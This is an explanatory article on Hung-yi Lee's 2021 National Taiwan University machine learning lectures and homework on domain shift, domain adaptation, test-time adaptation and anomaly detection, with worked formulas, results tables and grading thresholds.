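# Hung-yi Lee's Machine Learning 2021 lectures on domain adaptation, anomaly detection and lifelong learning

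## The 2021 course and the problem of domain shift

Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅) is a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at National Taiwan University in Taipei, where he works on speech and language processing. He received his doctorate there in 2012, then held a postdoctoral post at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national academy, and a visiting post at MIT, according to the university's *Hung-yi Lee (李宏毅)*. He also teaches machine learning, and his deep learning YouTube channel has over 350,000 subscribers, according to the university's *Principal Investigator* page.

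His Spring 2021 course dealt mainly with deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Students could take it as their first machine learning course. In *Machine Learning (ML) 2021*, his introduction for the Mandarin class, Lee (2021) set no entrance test or enrollment cap, but asked students to know calculus, linear algebra, probability and enough Python to read and change a sample program. Students could take the whole course online. Lee recorded the lectures, and students submitted their work over the web and ran their programs on Google Colab, a service that runs code on Google's computers. Instead of an exam, the course had fifteen homework assignments worth ten points each, and only a student's best ten counted.

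The course ran as two classes, one in Mandarin and one in English, with the same homework and deadlines. For the English lectures, speech recognition transcribed Lee's Mandarin, machine translation put the text into English, and speech synthesis read it aloud, with people correcting the text along the way.

Lee reused the recordings a year later. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2022 Spring* (2022) lists them as preparation for each week's lecture, and Lee told the 2022 students in *機器學習課程速覽* (a "quick tour" of the course) that class time would go to new material unrelated to the homework. So a viewer who follows the 2022 syllabus on one of the subjects below is mostly watching lectures from 2021.

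### Where the three subjects sat

Domain adaptation and lifelong learning each had a lecture. Domain adaptation shared an afternoon with reinforcement learning (training by reward), and lifelong learning shared one with network compression (making models smaller). Anomaly detection got only about half a dozen slides, under the heading "More Applications", near the end of Lee's *Auto-encoder*, a lecture on networks that compress an input and rebuild it. The last of those slides links to seven older videos that cover the topic in full. All three topics had a complete homework assignment.

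The introductory slides scheduled the English lectures one week after the Mandarin ones, but guest lectures and the midterm break stretched some of the gaps to two weeks. The lecture dates below are the planned dates from the Mandarin introduction and its English counterpart, Lee's *Machine Learning (ML) 2021* (2021). The homework dates come from National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning 2021 Spring* (2021).

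| Subject | Mandarin class | English class | Homework (both classes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection, within self-supervised learning | 16 April | 30 April | No. 8, 30 April to 21 May |
| Domain adaptation | 7 May | 21 May | No. 11, 21 May to 11 June |
| Lifelong learning | 4 June | 11 June | No. 14, 11 June to 2 July |

Lee came closest to grouping the three topics in his 2022 introduction, where a heading on advanced topics that are "not only about accuracy" covers them along with explainable AI, adversarial attacks and network compression. That year he also moved anomaly detection into the title of its lecture. He did not teach the three as a unit on robustness or present them as lectures on AI risk. They belong together because each deals with a trained model whose data have changed, and understanding why that is a problem requires knowing what training does.

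### What training does

Lee describes machine learning as looking for a function. The function might take a picture and return the word "cat", take a recording and return a sentence, or take a position in the board game Go and return the next move. Nobody can write such functions by hand, so a developer writes a formula with unknown numbers, called the model's parameters, and a computer finds their values. The straight line $y = b + wx$ has two parameters, $b$ and $w$. BERT, a language model that Lee often uses as an example, has 340 million.

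To choose among all the possible settings the computer needs a loss: a single number that measures how far the function's outputs are from the right answers on the training data. Training means making the loss small, and the standard way is gradient descent. The computer starts from some setting of the parameters, works out how steeply the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes, moves every parameter a little way downhill, and repeats:

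$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \, \nabla L(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slopes and $\eta$ for the learning rate, a step size that the developer sets. For example, with one parameter $w$, a loss of $(w-3)^2$ and a learning rate of 0.1, the slope at $w = 0$ is −6, so the first step moves $w$ to 0.6. The slope there is −4.8, so the second step moves $w$ to 1.08. Later steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a real network works the same way, with millions of parameters updated at once and the slopes computed only from the training data.

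A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. A neural classifier first computes a score for each class. A formula called softmax then turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and can be read as probabilities, and the classifier picks the class with the highest probability. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class, which is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and about 2.3 if it was 0.1. Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Because the probabilities must add up to 1, a digit classifier shown a photograph of a cat still divides all of its probability among the ten digits.

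In fine-tuning, the developer starts gradient descent from the parameters of an already trained model instead of random numbers, and continues training on new data, usually far less than was used the first time. People adapt BERT to particular tasks this way.

### Scoring on unseen data

A flexible enough function can reach a low loss on its training data but do badly on new data, because it has fit chance patterns in the training examples. This is called overfitting. The usual check is a test set, which is data not used in training. For most of the homework, students ran their models on test inputs whose labels they did not have and uploaded the answers to Kaggle, a website for machine learning competitions, or to JudgeBoi, the course's own version of it. One student's record, pai4451's *Machine Learning 2021*, shows 2,032 places on the leaderboard for the first assignment and 1,404 for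 the third.

Each leaderboard had two scores. Students saw the public score as soon as they uploaded their answers, but the private score only after the deadline. For the first assignment, National Taiwan University allowed five uploads a day, and students had to pick at most two of them for the private ranking before the competition closed. Lee wrote "Why?" next to these rules on his slides and left the class to work it out. The reason is that choosing between models can also cause overfitting. Someone who tries fifty models and keeps the one with the best public score has, in effect, used the public score for training, and some of that model's lead will be luck. Lee made the same point in 2022 about validation data, the examples that developers set aside for choosing between models. 簡's study notes on that course, *機器學習 2022*, record his remark that validation can count as a kind of training.

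Points in the National Taiwan University course depended on reaching thresholds, or baselines, named simple, medium, strong and boss, each with a public and a private version. In homework 7, students earned four points for handing in the code, one for each simple or medium baseline they reached, and half a point for each strong or boss baseline, for a maximum of ten. The split varied a little between assignments, and in homework 1 the public strong baseline was worth a full point. In homework 5, on translation, the baselines were scores on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. The simple baseline was 18.43 public and 17.61 private, and the medium baseline was 24.04 and 23.43. The sample code for the first assignment was enough to reach its simple baseline. Across the course, students who only ran the sample code earned a C-, those who followed the written hints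 earned an A-, and an A+ required ideas of their own or from research papers.

### The assumption underneath

A private leaderboard can reveal that a student got lucky on the public one, but it gives no protection if the model is later used on data that differ from everything in the competition. Every test score relies on an assumption, which Wong (2022) states in the university course notes *Distribution shift*: all examples come independently from one distribution, and $p_{\text{train}} = p_{\text{test}}$. A distribution here is the rule that gives the probability of each pairing of an input and a label. Accuracy on a large test set is a fair estimate of accuracy in use if the two distributions are the same, but it may be a very poor one if they differ, and the test score won't show the difference. The textbook chapter *Environment and Distribution Shift*, from Dive into Deep Learning,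 traces many failed deployments to developers who never asked where their data came from.

An example Lee uses to teach explainable AI also shows how a high score can mislead. He trained a network to tell Pokémon from Digimon, two families of cartoon creatures, and it reached 98.4% accuracy on test images. The Pokémon pictures were all PNG files, whose transparent backgrounds turned black on loading, while most of the Digimon pictures were JPEGs. The network was sorting the creatures by background colour. Its accuracy stayed high because the test images had the same difference in backgrounds as the training images, and would presumably collapse on Pokémon pictures saved as JPEGs.

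A model that does well in training and badly in testing may have either of two problems, which need different remedies. The course's troubleshooting guide, as recorded in 簡's notes, distinguishes overfitting from "mismatch". More training data or a less flexible model can reduce overfitting, but neither helps with mismatch, where the training and test data have different distributions. For example, training on more black-and-white digits will not do much to help a network recognise coloured ones.

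### Domain shift and its three kinds

Lee opens *Domain Adaptation* with this case. He tells the students that, by this stage of the course, training a classifier is no big deal. He then shows a digit classifier that scores 99.5% on data like its training data and 57.5% on coloured digits. He credits the figures to *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, a 2015 paper by Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky. Guessing among ten digits would score about 10%, so the classifier kept much of what it had learned. But its error rate rose from 0.5% to 42.5% on images that a person can still read.

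Lee calls the cause domain shift, meaning that the training and testing data have different distributions. The labeled data a model trains on form the source domain, and the data it has to work on form the target domain. The problem extends well beyond digits. MIT's *Lecture Notes 15* (2024) gives examples of financial markets that change over time, hospitals with different patients, and speakers with different accents.

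One of Lee's slides pictures three ways in which the domains can differ.

The inputs can change while their meaning stays the same. For example, a 4 is still a 4 whether it is black-and-white or coloured. The input distribution $p(x)$ changes, but $p(y \mid x)$, the probability of label $y$ given input $x$, does not. Statisticians call this covariate shift.

The proportions of the labels can change between training and testing, which Lee illustrates with two bar charts showing different mixes of digits. Suppose a scrawl looks as much like a 1 as a 7. If the training data held equal numbers of 1s and 7s, the classifier should give even odds. But if 7s are nine times as common as 1s in the target domain, the same scrawl is a 7 with probability 0.9. The classifier will still give even odds, which are now wrong even though the digits look the same as before.

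The same input can also take a different label. On Lee's slide, an image labelled "0" in the source domain is labelled "1" in the target domain. Dates are a more realistic example, since 03/04 means 3 April in London and 4 March in New York. This kind of shift is the hardest to detect because the inputs may look exactly as they did before. Unlabelled target data can show that the inputs have changed and, with some further assumptions, that the label proportions have changed, but detecting a change in what the labels mean requires at least a few target labels or advance knowledge of the change.

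Real shifts often mix the three kinds. A hospital with older patients may have both different-looking scans and more disease. The methods in the rest of Lee's lecture mainly address the first kind, changed inputs, and their success with colour is little evidence of how well they handle the other two.

Anyone who has to use a model under such conditions faces three questions. The first is whether the developer can adapt it to the target domain. If there are some labelled examples, the developer can try fine-tuning, though Lee warns that it is easy to overfit a handful of them. If there are only unlabelled examples, the developer can try a method such as domain-adversarial training. The second question is whether the model can detect an unfamiliar input and output "I do not know", as Lee puts it in the 2022 introduction, when the input is neither a Pokémon nor a Digimon. The third is whether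 the model can learn from the new data without losing its old skills, since plain fine-tuning can cause catastrophic forgetting.

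## Domain adaptation: making a model work on unlabelled new data

A developer's options for handling domain shift depend on what they know about the target domain. Lee distinguishes four cases: a few target examples with labels, many without labels, a few without labels, and no target examples at all. Most of his lecture deals with the second case, which is common because unlabelled data are easy to collect. A hospital can store every scan from a new machine, but a doctor has to read each scan to label it.

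If a few target examples are labelled, the developer can fine-tune the source-trained model on them, using a small learning rate and few passes over the data to limit overfitting.

At the other extreme, called domain generalization, the developer has no target examples and must prepare the model for unknown shifts. Lee illustrates this with pictures of cats and dogs. If the training pictures come in several styles, such as photographs, sketches and paintings, a network may learn to ignore style and so handle a new one. If they come in only one style, the developer can alter them to create others. Both approaches rely on the target differing from the training data in roughly the ways that the training styles differ from each other.

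### Domain-adversarial training

With many unlabelled target examples, the usual aim is to make the network represent the two domains similarly. Lee splits a classifier into a feature extractor, which turns an image into a vector of numbers called features, followed by a label predictor, which turns the features into a class. If the extractor learned to ignore colour, black-and-white and coloured digits would produce features with the same distribution, and a label predictor trained on one should work on the other.

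To get such features, domain-adversarial training adds a third network, the domain classifier, which takes the features and predicts whether they came from a source image or a target image. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The computer takes a batch of images, half of them labelled source images and half unlabelled target images, and runs them all through the feature extractor.
2. The label predictor classifies the source images. Its cross-entropy loss is $L$.
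3. The domain classifier predicts the domain of every image. Its cross-entropy loss is $L_d$. This needs no class labels, because the developer knows which dataset each image came from.
4. The computer updates the label predictor to lower $L$, the domain classifier to lower $L_d$, and the feature extractor to lower $L$ while raising $L_d$.

In Lee's notation, with $\theta_p$, $\theta_d$ and $\theta_f$ for the parameters of the label predictor, domain classifier and feature extractor, the three goals are

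$$\theta_p^* = \arg\min_{\theta_p} L, \qquad \theta_d^* = \arg\min_{\theta_d} L_d, \qquad \theta_f^* = \arg\min_{\theta_f} \,(L - L_d)\;?$$

Lee compares the extractor and the domain classifier to the generator and discriminator of a generative adversarial network, in which one network makes images and the other learns to tell them from real ones.

On one slide, Lee asks whether the extractor could just output zero every time. It couldn't, because its goal includes a low $L$, so its features have to keep the information that separates the digits. If every image had the same features, the domain classifier could do no better than give even odds, and $L_d$ would be $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. But the label predictor would also be unable to tell the images apart. With ten equally common digits, its accuracy would be 10% and its loss $\ln 10$, or about 2.30.

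The question mark at the end of the formula is Lee's. Raising $L_d$ as far as possible does not necessarily make the domains indistinguishable. Suppose the domain classifier gives a probability of 0.99 to the wrong domain for every image. Its loss is then about 4.6, far above the 0.69 it would get by giving each domain a probability of 0.5, so the extractor does very well on its objective. But the classifier still separates the domains perfectly, since reversing its answers would make them all correct.

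The formula works if the domain classifier is flexible enough and fully trained after every change to the extractor. In that case $L_d$ never exceeds 0.69, because the classifier could always give even odds, and it reaches 0.69 only when the two feature distributions match. In practice the networks take turns making small updates, so the domain classifier may not be fully trained when the extractor changes. A loss that pushed the classifier's output towards even odds would not reward the extractor for making the classifier confidently wrong.

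### The 2015 design and its results

The method comes from the paper behind Lee's opening figures, which appeared at a conference in 2015. In it, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014), in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, trained all three networks together using a small device called a gradient reversal layer. This layer sits between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes features forward unchanged, but when the slopes of $L_d$ come back through it during training, it multiplies them by $-\lambda$. The extractor's update is then

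$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \eta\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_d}{\partial \theta_f}\right)$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much matching the domains counts relative to classifying the source images. An untrained domain classifier gives mostly noise, so Ganin and Lempitsky raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0 towards 1, reaching 0.46 after a tenth of the training and 0.99 halfway through. They also tried training the extractor on swapped domain labels. This can give stronger gradients early on, but it rewards the extractor for making the domain classifier confidently wrong, and they saw no significant improvement.

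The adapted network was compared with one trained only on source data and one trained on labelled target data. The latter's performance is roughly the best that adaptation could achieve.

| Source and target | Source only | Adapted | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-and-white digits to digits blended into colour photographs | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Computer-generated numbers to photographed house numbers | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
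| Photographed house numbers to black-and-white digits | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Computer-generated traffic signs to photographed ones | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

On the coloured digits, adaptation closed 58% of the gap between the source-only network and the one trained with target labels, but it closed only 29% when going from house numbers to black-and-white digits. It failed in the opposite direction, and Ganin and Lempitsky knew of no unsupervised method that succeeded there. The black-and-white digits are much less varied than the house numbers, and a network trained only on them produced clearly separate features for the two domains.

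The method can also use a few target labels. When Ganin and Lempitsky added 1,280 labelled photographs of traffic signs, the network had a clearly lower error than one trained on those photographs alone or on the computer-generated signs alone. They described this as a first result that needed more testing.

### Why matched features can still give wrong answers

Lee's main criticism is that the method matches the two domains as a whole without ensuring that their classes match. His drawing shows two source classes on either side of a decision boundary, the line where the classifier's answer changes. The target points cover the same area as the source points, so a domain classifier could not separate them, but they do not fall clearly on one side of the boundary or the other.

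*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) proved that a model can have perfectly matched features and zero source error, yet get every target input wrong. In the paper's example, each input is a single number. Source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0 and have label 1 if they are above −0.5. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2 and have label 1 if they are below 1.5. One simple rule, "label 1 if the input is between −0.5 and 1.5", labels both domains correctly.

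Now suppose the feature extractor adds 1 to every source input and subtracts 1 from every target input. Both domains are then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no domain classifier can tell them apart. But the label is 1 above 0.5 in the source and below 0.5 in the target. For example, a source input of −0.2 and a target input of 1.8 both become 0.8, but their correct labels are 1 and 0. Because the two domains have opposite labels at each feature value, any classifier's two error rates add up to 100%, and reducing its error on the source increases its error on the target.

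In this example, the extractor created a conflict between labels that did not exist in the inputs, which limits the usual justification for the method. Matching the features and keeping the source error low is enough if the same input has the same label in both domains and the same feature vector has the same label in both domains. The developer may have good reason to believe the first condition, but cannot check the second without target labels.

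A change in label proportions causes another problem, which is easy to see by counting. Suppose half the source images are 7s and half are 1s, while 90% of the target images are 7s. If the features match perfectly, any classifier must answer "7" equally often in both domains. If it does so half the time, it gets at least 40% of the target images wrong, and if it does so 90% of the time, it gets at least 40% of the source images wrong. Anything in between splits the damage. Zhao and colleagues proved a general version for two classes:

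$$\varepsilon_S + \varepsilon_T \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{JS}(Y_S, Y_T) - d_{JS}(Z_S, Z_T)\right)^2$$

Here $\varepsilon_S$ and $\varepsilon_T$ are the source and target error rates, $Y$ is the labels, $Z$ is the features, and $d_{JS}$ is a distance between distributions that runs from 0 to 1. The bound applies when the labels differ between domains at least as much as the features do. It is loose. For the 1s and 7s, it guarantees a combined error of at least about 7%, while counting gives 40%. But it also shows that if the label proportions differ, matching the features more closely forces more errors.

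Zhao and colleagues also ran domain-adversarial training on four pairs of digit datasets with different label proportions. Target accuracy rose quickly, peaked within about ten iterations and then slowly fell. A developer without target labels can't see this peak. Ganin and Lempitsky had suggested judging adaptation by two things a developer can measure, a low source error and a high domain-classifier error. But in these experiments, error on the source training data kept falling even after target accuracy had peaked.

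Adaptation can make a model perform worse than it would without adaptation. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) gives a constructed example in which adversarial adaptation scores below random guessing, although a classifier trained only on the source domain works on the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) concludes that successful adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things nobody can observe. These are worst cases, and the gains in the table above are real. But a developer without target labels cannot tell whether adaptation has helped or hurt, so it is worth labelling at least a small target sample to check.

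### Keeping target data away from the boundary

Lee's remedy for classes that don't line up is to push unlabelled target points away from the decision boundary. Nobody knows which class a target point belongs to, but if the classes form separate clusters, the boundary should run through the gaps between them. A point far from the boundary gets a confident prediction. The standard measure of confidence is entropy:

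$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

With five classes, a prediction of 0.96 for one class and 0.01 for each of the other four has an entropy of 0.22 nats (using natural logarithms). A uniform prediction of 0.2 for each class has the maximum entropy, 1.61. Adding the average entropy of the target predictions to the loss therefore pushes the network to assign most of the probability to one class.

A network can be confidently wrong, so low entropy doesn't mean a prediction is right. The network could also reach zero entropy by putting every target image in the same class. The method works best when the network already gets most target examples right, because the clusters then end up on the correct side of the decision boundary.

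Lee points to two methods that use decision boundaries. DIRT-T (Decision-boundary Iterative Refinement Training with a Teacher) refines an adapted model on the target data in small steps, using the previous version of the model as a teacher to limit each step. *Maximum Classifier Discrepancy for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2017) puts two label predictors on top of one feature extractor. Both learn to classify the source data. Training then makes them disagree as much as possible on target data, which identifies target points whose class the source labels do not determine, and updates the extractor to remove the disagreement. A gradient reversal layer can do both updates in one step, with about the same performance at labelling the parts of an image.

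### Domains with different classes

All of this assumes that the source and target domains contain the same classes. If the source has cats and dogs but the target has cats and foxes, matching the entire domains will push the foxes towards the dogs. Lee ends his treatment of unlabelled data with universal domain adaptation, where the developer does not know in advance which classes the domains share. The method has to match only the examples that seem to belong to shared classes and mark the remaining target examples as unknown. *VisDA-2021 Competition Universal Domain Adaptation to Improve Performance on Out-of-Distribution Data* describes a 2021 competition on this problem for image classifiers.

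### Homework 11: from photographs to drawings

For the domain adaptation assignment, students had to classify 100,000 unlabelled greyscale drawings from ten classes. They were also given 5,000 labelled colour photographs of the same classes, 500 per class. The assignment's motivating example was labelling 3D scenes, which is expensive for real images but easy for simulated ones, such as scenes from the video game Grand Theft Auto V.

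The course reused the data in later years. National Taiwan University's *Machine Learning HW11* (2023) gives these public thresholds and advice for that year's class:

| 2023 threshold | Accuracy | Suggested approach | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 44.3% | Run the sample code | Under 1 hour |
| Medium | 66.0% | Choose a suitable $\lambda$ and train longer | 2 to 4 hours |
| Strong | 75.3% | Use a more advanced method, such as DIRT-T or Maximum Classifier Discrepancy | 5 to 6 hours |
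| Boss | 81.1% | Add better tuning, combined models or other adaptation methods | Not given |

In 2021, pai4451 scored 78.8% on the public leaderboard and 78.7% on the private one, ranking 268th of 1,061, though those scores would have passed the 2023 strong threshold. In notes on Lee's 2022 homework, a student reports passing that year's medium threshold with 1,000 passes over the data and a $\lambda$ of 0.7, and the strong one by switching to Ganin and Lempitsky's gradual schedule. The student also ran an edge detector over the photographs to make them look more like drawings, which removes much of the domain shift before training starts.

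As another hint, the course told students that the test classes are balanced, with about 10,000 drawings each. If a model puts 20,000 drawings in one class, about half of those answers must be wrong. Students can add a penalty when the average prediction strays from 10% per class, which also stops entropy minimisation from putting everything in one class. The photographs are balanced too, so the label proportions match, which rules out the errors that Zhao and colleagues trace to different proportions. The 2023 instructions include a sample curve on which test accuracy keeps improving even as the model overfits the photographs, unlike the falling curves in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The balanced classes may partly explain this difference.

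Developers outside a course rarely get such a hint or a public leaderboard. The leaderboard let students choose $\lambda$ by indirectly using target labels they never saw. The homework was therefore somewhat easier than adapting a model with no target labels.

### Test-time training, and Lee's return to it in 2025

In the remaining case, only a few unlabelled target examples are available, or just one. Lee's 2021 slides mention test-time training here and link to a paper. Lee explains the idea at length in a 2025 lecture on lifelong learning for general-purpose models. The model trains briefly on the input it has just received, with no label or feedback, and then answers.

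Since there is no label, one option is to train on a side task whose labels can be generated automatically. For example, one can turn a picture of a bird upside down and train the network to recognise that it has been rotated by 180 degrees. The bird classifier shares its early layers with the rotation task, so those layers also adapt to the new picture. Another option is to fine-tune on the labelled training examples most similar to the input. Lee compares this to fitting a curve with a straight line. No line fits the whole curve, but one fitted near the input may be good enough there.

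A third option is entropy minimisation. *Listen, Adapt, Better WER* (Lin, Li and Lee, 2022) applies it to speech recognition one recording at a time, using a method called Single-Utterance Test-time Adaptation (SUTA). The recogniser cuts a recording into short frames and gives each frame a probability for every character and for a "blank". SUTA lowers the average entropy of these probabilities, ignoring frames where the blank is most likely, and adds a second loss that discourages confusion between pairs of characters. After ten gradient steps on part of the network, the model transcribes the recording, then returns to its original parameters before the next recording. The ten steps take about 0.115 seconds for each second of speech.

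Frames where the model is already confident have almost no effect on an entropy loss, so the update depends mostly on the uncertain frames, which are the least reliable. Lin and colleagues fixed this by dividing the scores by 2.5 before applying softmax, which flattens the probabilities so that confident frames also affect the update. On speech recorded in noisy places, SUTA cut the word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words, divided by the number of words spoken) from 31.2% to 29.9% without this step and to 25.0% with it.

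| Test speech | No adaptation | SUTA |
|---|---|---|
| Audiobooks, like the training data | 8.6% | 7.3% |
| The same audiobooks with strong added noise | 24.4% | 16.7% |
| Speech in noisy places | 31.2% | 25.0% |
| Volunteers reading Wikipedia sentences | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| TED talks | 13.2% | 11.9% |

The error fell on every set, even on speech like the training data. It was still well above that of other models trained on the target data, which had error rates of 5.8% in noisy places, 15.4% for the volunteers and 5.6% for the TED talks.

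SUTA discards its updates after each recording. Lee says that keeping them would be closer to what most people imagine when they hear that an AI learns. But an update that suits one recording can make the model worse on the next, which Lee's slides label catastrophic forgetting. Lin, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Continual Test-time Adaptation for End-to-end Speech Recognition on Noisy Speech*, tested a version of SUTA that never resets. They had to limit it to one step per recording because more steps caused it to collapse, and even then it sometimes did worse than the original model.

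Their alternative, Dynamic SUTA, updates the model at two speeds. For each recording, the model takes ten quick steps from its current starting point, transcribes the speech and discards those steps. After every five recordings, it makes one slow update to the starting point, using the average loss over the five. On speech mixed with noise from neighbours, this gave a word error rate of 36.3%, compared with over 100% for ordinary SUTA, which is possible because extra words count as errors. The unadapted model was already very poor on that noise, and ten steps from there increase its confidence in bad guesses without improving them.

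Slow updates can still fail when the type of noise changes, so Dynamic SUTA also resets the model when it detects a domain shift. After each reset, it uses a fixed number of recordings to establish a baseline for the current noise. For each recording in the second half of this period, it computes the difference between the loss of a model adapted to this noise and the loss of the original model, then records the mean and spread of these differences. It then checks each later batch of five recordings and restores the original parameters if the batch's average difference is more than two standard errors above the baseline mean. This requires no outside signal that the noise has changed, but a reset erases what the model had learned about the old noise, so the model has to adapt from scratch if that noise returns.

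## Anomaly detection: recognising inputs unlike the training data

Most of the methods above assume that someone knows the data have changed, but an ordinary classifier does not indicate when this happens. Anomaly detection tries to do so. In Lee's setup, the developer has training examples $x^1, \dots, x^N$ and wants a function that decides whether a new input $x$ is similar to them. An input that is not similar is an anomaly.

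What counts as an anomaly therefore depends on the training set. A wolf is an anomaly to a detector trained on dogs, but not to one trained on wolves. Lee's applications are fraudulent card payments, attacks on computer networks and cancer cells, but anomalies don't have to be bad. An astronomer may search for them hoping to find an unusual star.

Anomaly detection is hard to treat as classification with two classes, normal and anomalous, partly because anomalous inputs don't really form a class. If the normal examples are Pokémon, the anomalous class has to include teapots, people and the characters of every other cartoon, and no training set could cover them all. Anomalies are also hard to collect. *Anomaly Detection*, a set of notes on Lee's teaching, gives the example of a bank, where most records are of normal transactions.

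The 2021 lecture goes straight from this problem to the auto-encoder. The other two methods below, and the example of how to evaluate a detector, come from seven videos Lee made in 2019, which the lecture links to.

### Thresholding a classifier's confidence

If the normal examples have class labels, the developer can train an ordinary classifier on them and have it answer "unknown" when it is unsure. This is known as open-set recognition. Lee's example is a network that names characters from the television cartoon *The Simpsons* with 96% accuracy. Its confidence $c(x)$ is the highest probability in its softmax output, and the detector compares this with a threshold $\lambda$:

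$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \text{normal} & \text{if } c(x) > \lambda \\ \text{anomaly} & \text{if } c(x) \le \lambda \end{cases}$$

When Lee ran about 15,000 pictures of other cartoon characters through the network, only about 1,400 passed as Simpsons characters. He recommends trying this method first because it is simple and often works well. The training set can consist entirely of Simpsons characters, but to choose $\lambda$, the developer needs a validation set that also includes anomalies.

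The method fails when an anomaly strongly shows a feature the classifier relies on. A classifier for cats and dogs will probably have low confidence on an alpaca, but it may give a tiger a higher cat score than any real cat. Most Simpsons characters have yellow faces, and when Lee coloured an anime character's face and his own yellow, a classifier for Simpsons characters was as confident about them as about real Simpsons characters.

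One remedy is to train the classifier to give low confidence on anomalies, using either collected examples or ones made by a generative network. This brings back the problem of finding anomalies that resemble the ones the detector will meet. Entropy minimisation, the adaptation method described earlier, instead makes a model more confident on unfamiliar inputs, so a confidence threshold chosen beforehand may no longer work.

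### Fitting a probability density

Without class labels, we cannot train a classifier and use its confidence to detect anomalies. *8. HUNG-YI LEE 2022 ML*, a student's notes, records Lee's distinction between clean training data, which are all normal, and polluted data, which include a few anomalies. His example of unlabelled data is Twitch Plays Pokémon, an online event in which a crowd controlled a single game by typing commands. Some players were trolls who did not want the group to finish. Lee assumes that most players did want to finish and asks whether a detector could pick out the trolls.

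He describes each player by a vector. One number is the share of the player's messages that are spam, and another is the share of commands sent in "anarchy" mode, when the game carried out a randomly chosen command instead of the most popular one. The detector then fits a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, density to the players:

$$f_{\mu,\Sigma}(x) = \frac{1}{(2\pi)^{D/2}|\Sigma|^{1/2}} \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(x-\mu)^T \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)\right)$$

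Here $D$ is the number of features, $\mu$ is the centre and $\Sigma$ describes the spread in each direction. Choosing $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ to make the observed players most probable gives the average and covariance of the data. A player whose density falls below a threshold is an anomaly. Suppose spam makes up 10% of the average player's messages, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. A player with 30% spam is four standard deviations above the average, where the density is about 3,000 times lower than at the centre.

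Lee also tries five features, adding how often a player presses START, agrees with the majority and goes against it. He warns that a Gaussian is a strong assumption. If the normal players form two separate clusters, the fitted density is highest at their average, which may be in the empty space between the clusters, and a player there would be rated the most normal of all. More flexible density models can avoid this. Lee also mentions one-class support vector machines and isolation forests, two older methods that need no labels.

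### Rebuilding the input

An auto-encoder has two networks. The encoder $E$ compresses an input into a short vector, and the decoder $D$ rebuilds the input from that vector. Training makes the copy as close as possible to the original. This can work because real data vary in fewer ways than their size suggests. An image of 3 × 3 pixels contains nine numbers, but if only a few patterns occur, two numbers may be enough to tell them apart.

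Lee trains an auto-encoder on real human faces. It should have learned to rebuild a new face, but not a picture of something else, so the anomaly score is the reconstruction error:

$$s(x) = \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

The method needs no labels or anomalies for training, and no assumption about the shape of the data's distribution. It assumes that a network trained to copy normal inputs will copy other inputs badly, although its training loss does not require this.

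### How to score a detector

Accuracy is a poor measure here because anomalies are usually rare. In Lee's example of a test with 100 Simpsons pictures and 5 anomalies, a detector that flags nothing is right 95.2% of the time. He instead compares two thresholds by assigning a penalty to each kind of error. In one version the penalty is 100 for a false alarm and 1 for a miss, and in the other the penalties are reversed. The table also includes the detector that flags nothing.

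| | Anomalies caught | False alarms | Accuracy | Cost if false alarms are expensive | Cost if misses are expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag nothing | 0 | 0 | 95.2% | 5 | 500 |
| Lower threshold | 1 | 1 | 95.2% | 104 | 401 |
| Higher threshold | 2 | 6 | 91.4% | 603 | 306 |

The higher threshold has the lowest accuracy but is the best choice if misses do serious harm, as they do in cancer screening. If false alarms do serious harm, neither threshold is worth using.

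ROC AUC measures a detector without choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random anomaly gets a higher score than a random normal input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. NTU's *Machine Learning Homework 8*, the university's instructions for the anomaly detection assignment, works through five samples:

| Anomaly score | True label |
|---|---|
| 862,365 | Anomaly |
| 848,171 | Normal |
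| 256,676 | Anomaly |
| 152,435 | Normal |
| 11,383 | Normal |

Two anomalies and three normal samples make six pairs of one anomaly and one normal sample. One anomaly ranks above all three normal samples and the other ranks above two, so five of the six pairs are in the right order and the ROC AUC is 5/6, or 0.833.

According to the instructions, a good detector should leave a large gap between the two groups' scores, but ROC AUC measures only the order of the scores. It also doesn't depend on how rare anomalies are. Suppose a detector flags 90% of anomalies and 10% of normal inputs. Then 90% of its flags are correct when half of all inputs are anomalies, but fewer than 1% are correct when one input in a thousand is an anomaly, even though the ROC AUC is the same.

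### Homework 8: faces from another distribution

Students received about 140,000 human faces for training, as colour images of 64 × 64 pixels. The test set had 10,000 more faces from the same distribution and 10,000 from other distributions, which were the anomalies. NTU banned extra data and pretrained models. Each threshold came with a suggested approach and the size of the course's own model.

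| Threshold | Public ROC AUC | Suggested approach | Parameters | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.640 | Fully connected auto-encoder | 3,176,419 | About 30 minutes |
| Medium | 0.757 | Convolutional auto-encoder with few layers and small batches | 47,355 | About 30 minutes |
| Strong | 0.813 | Add batch normalisation and train longer | 47,595 | 4 to 5 hours |
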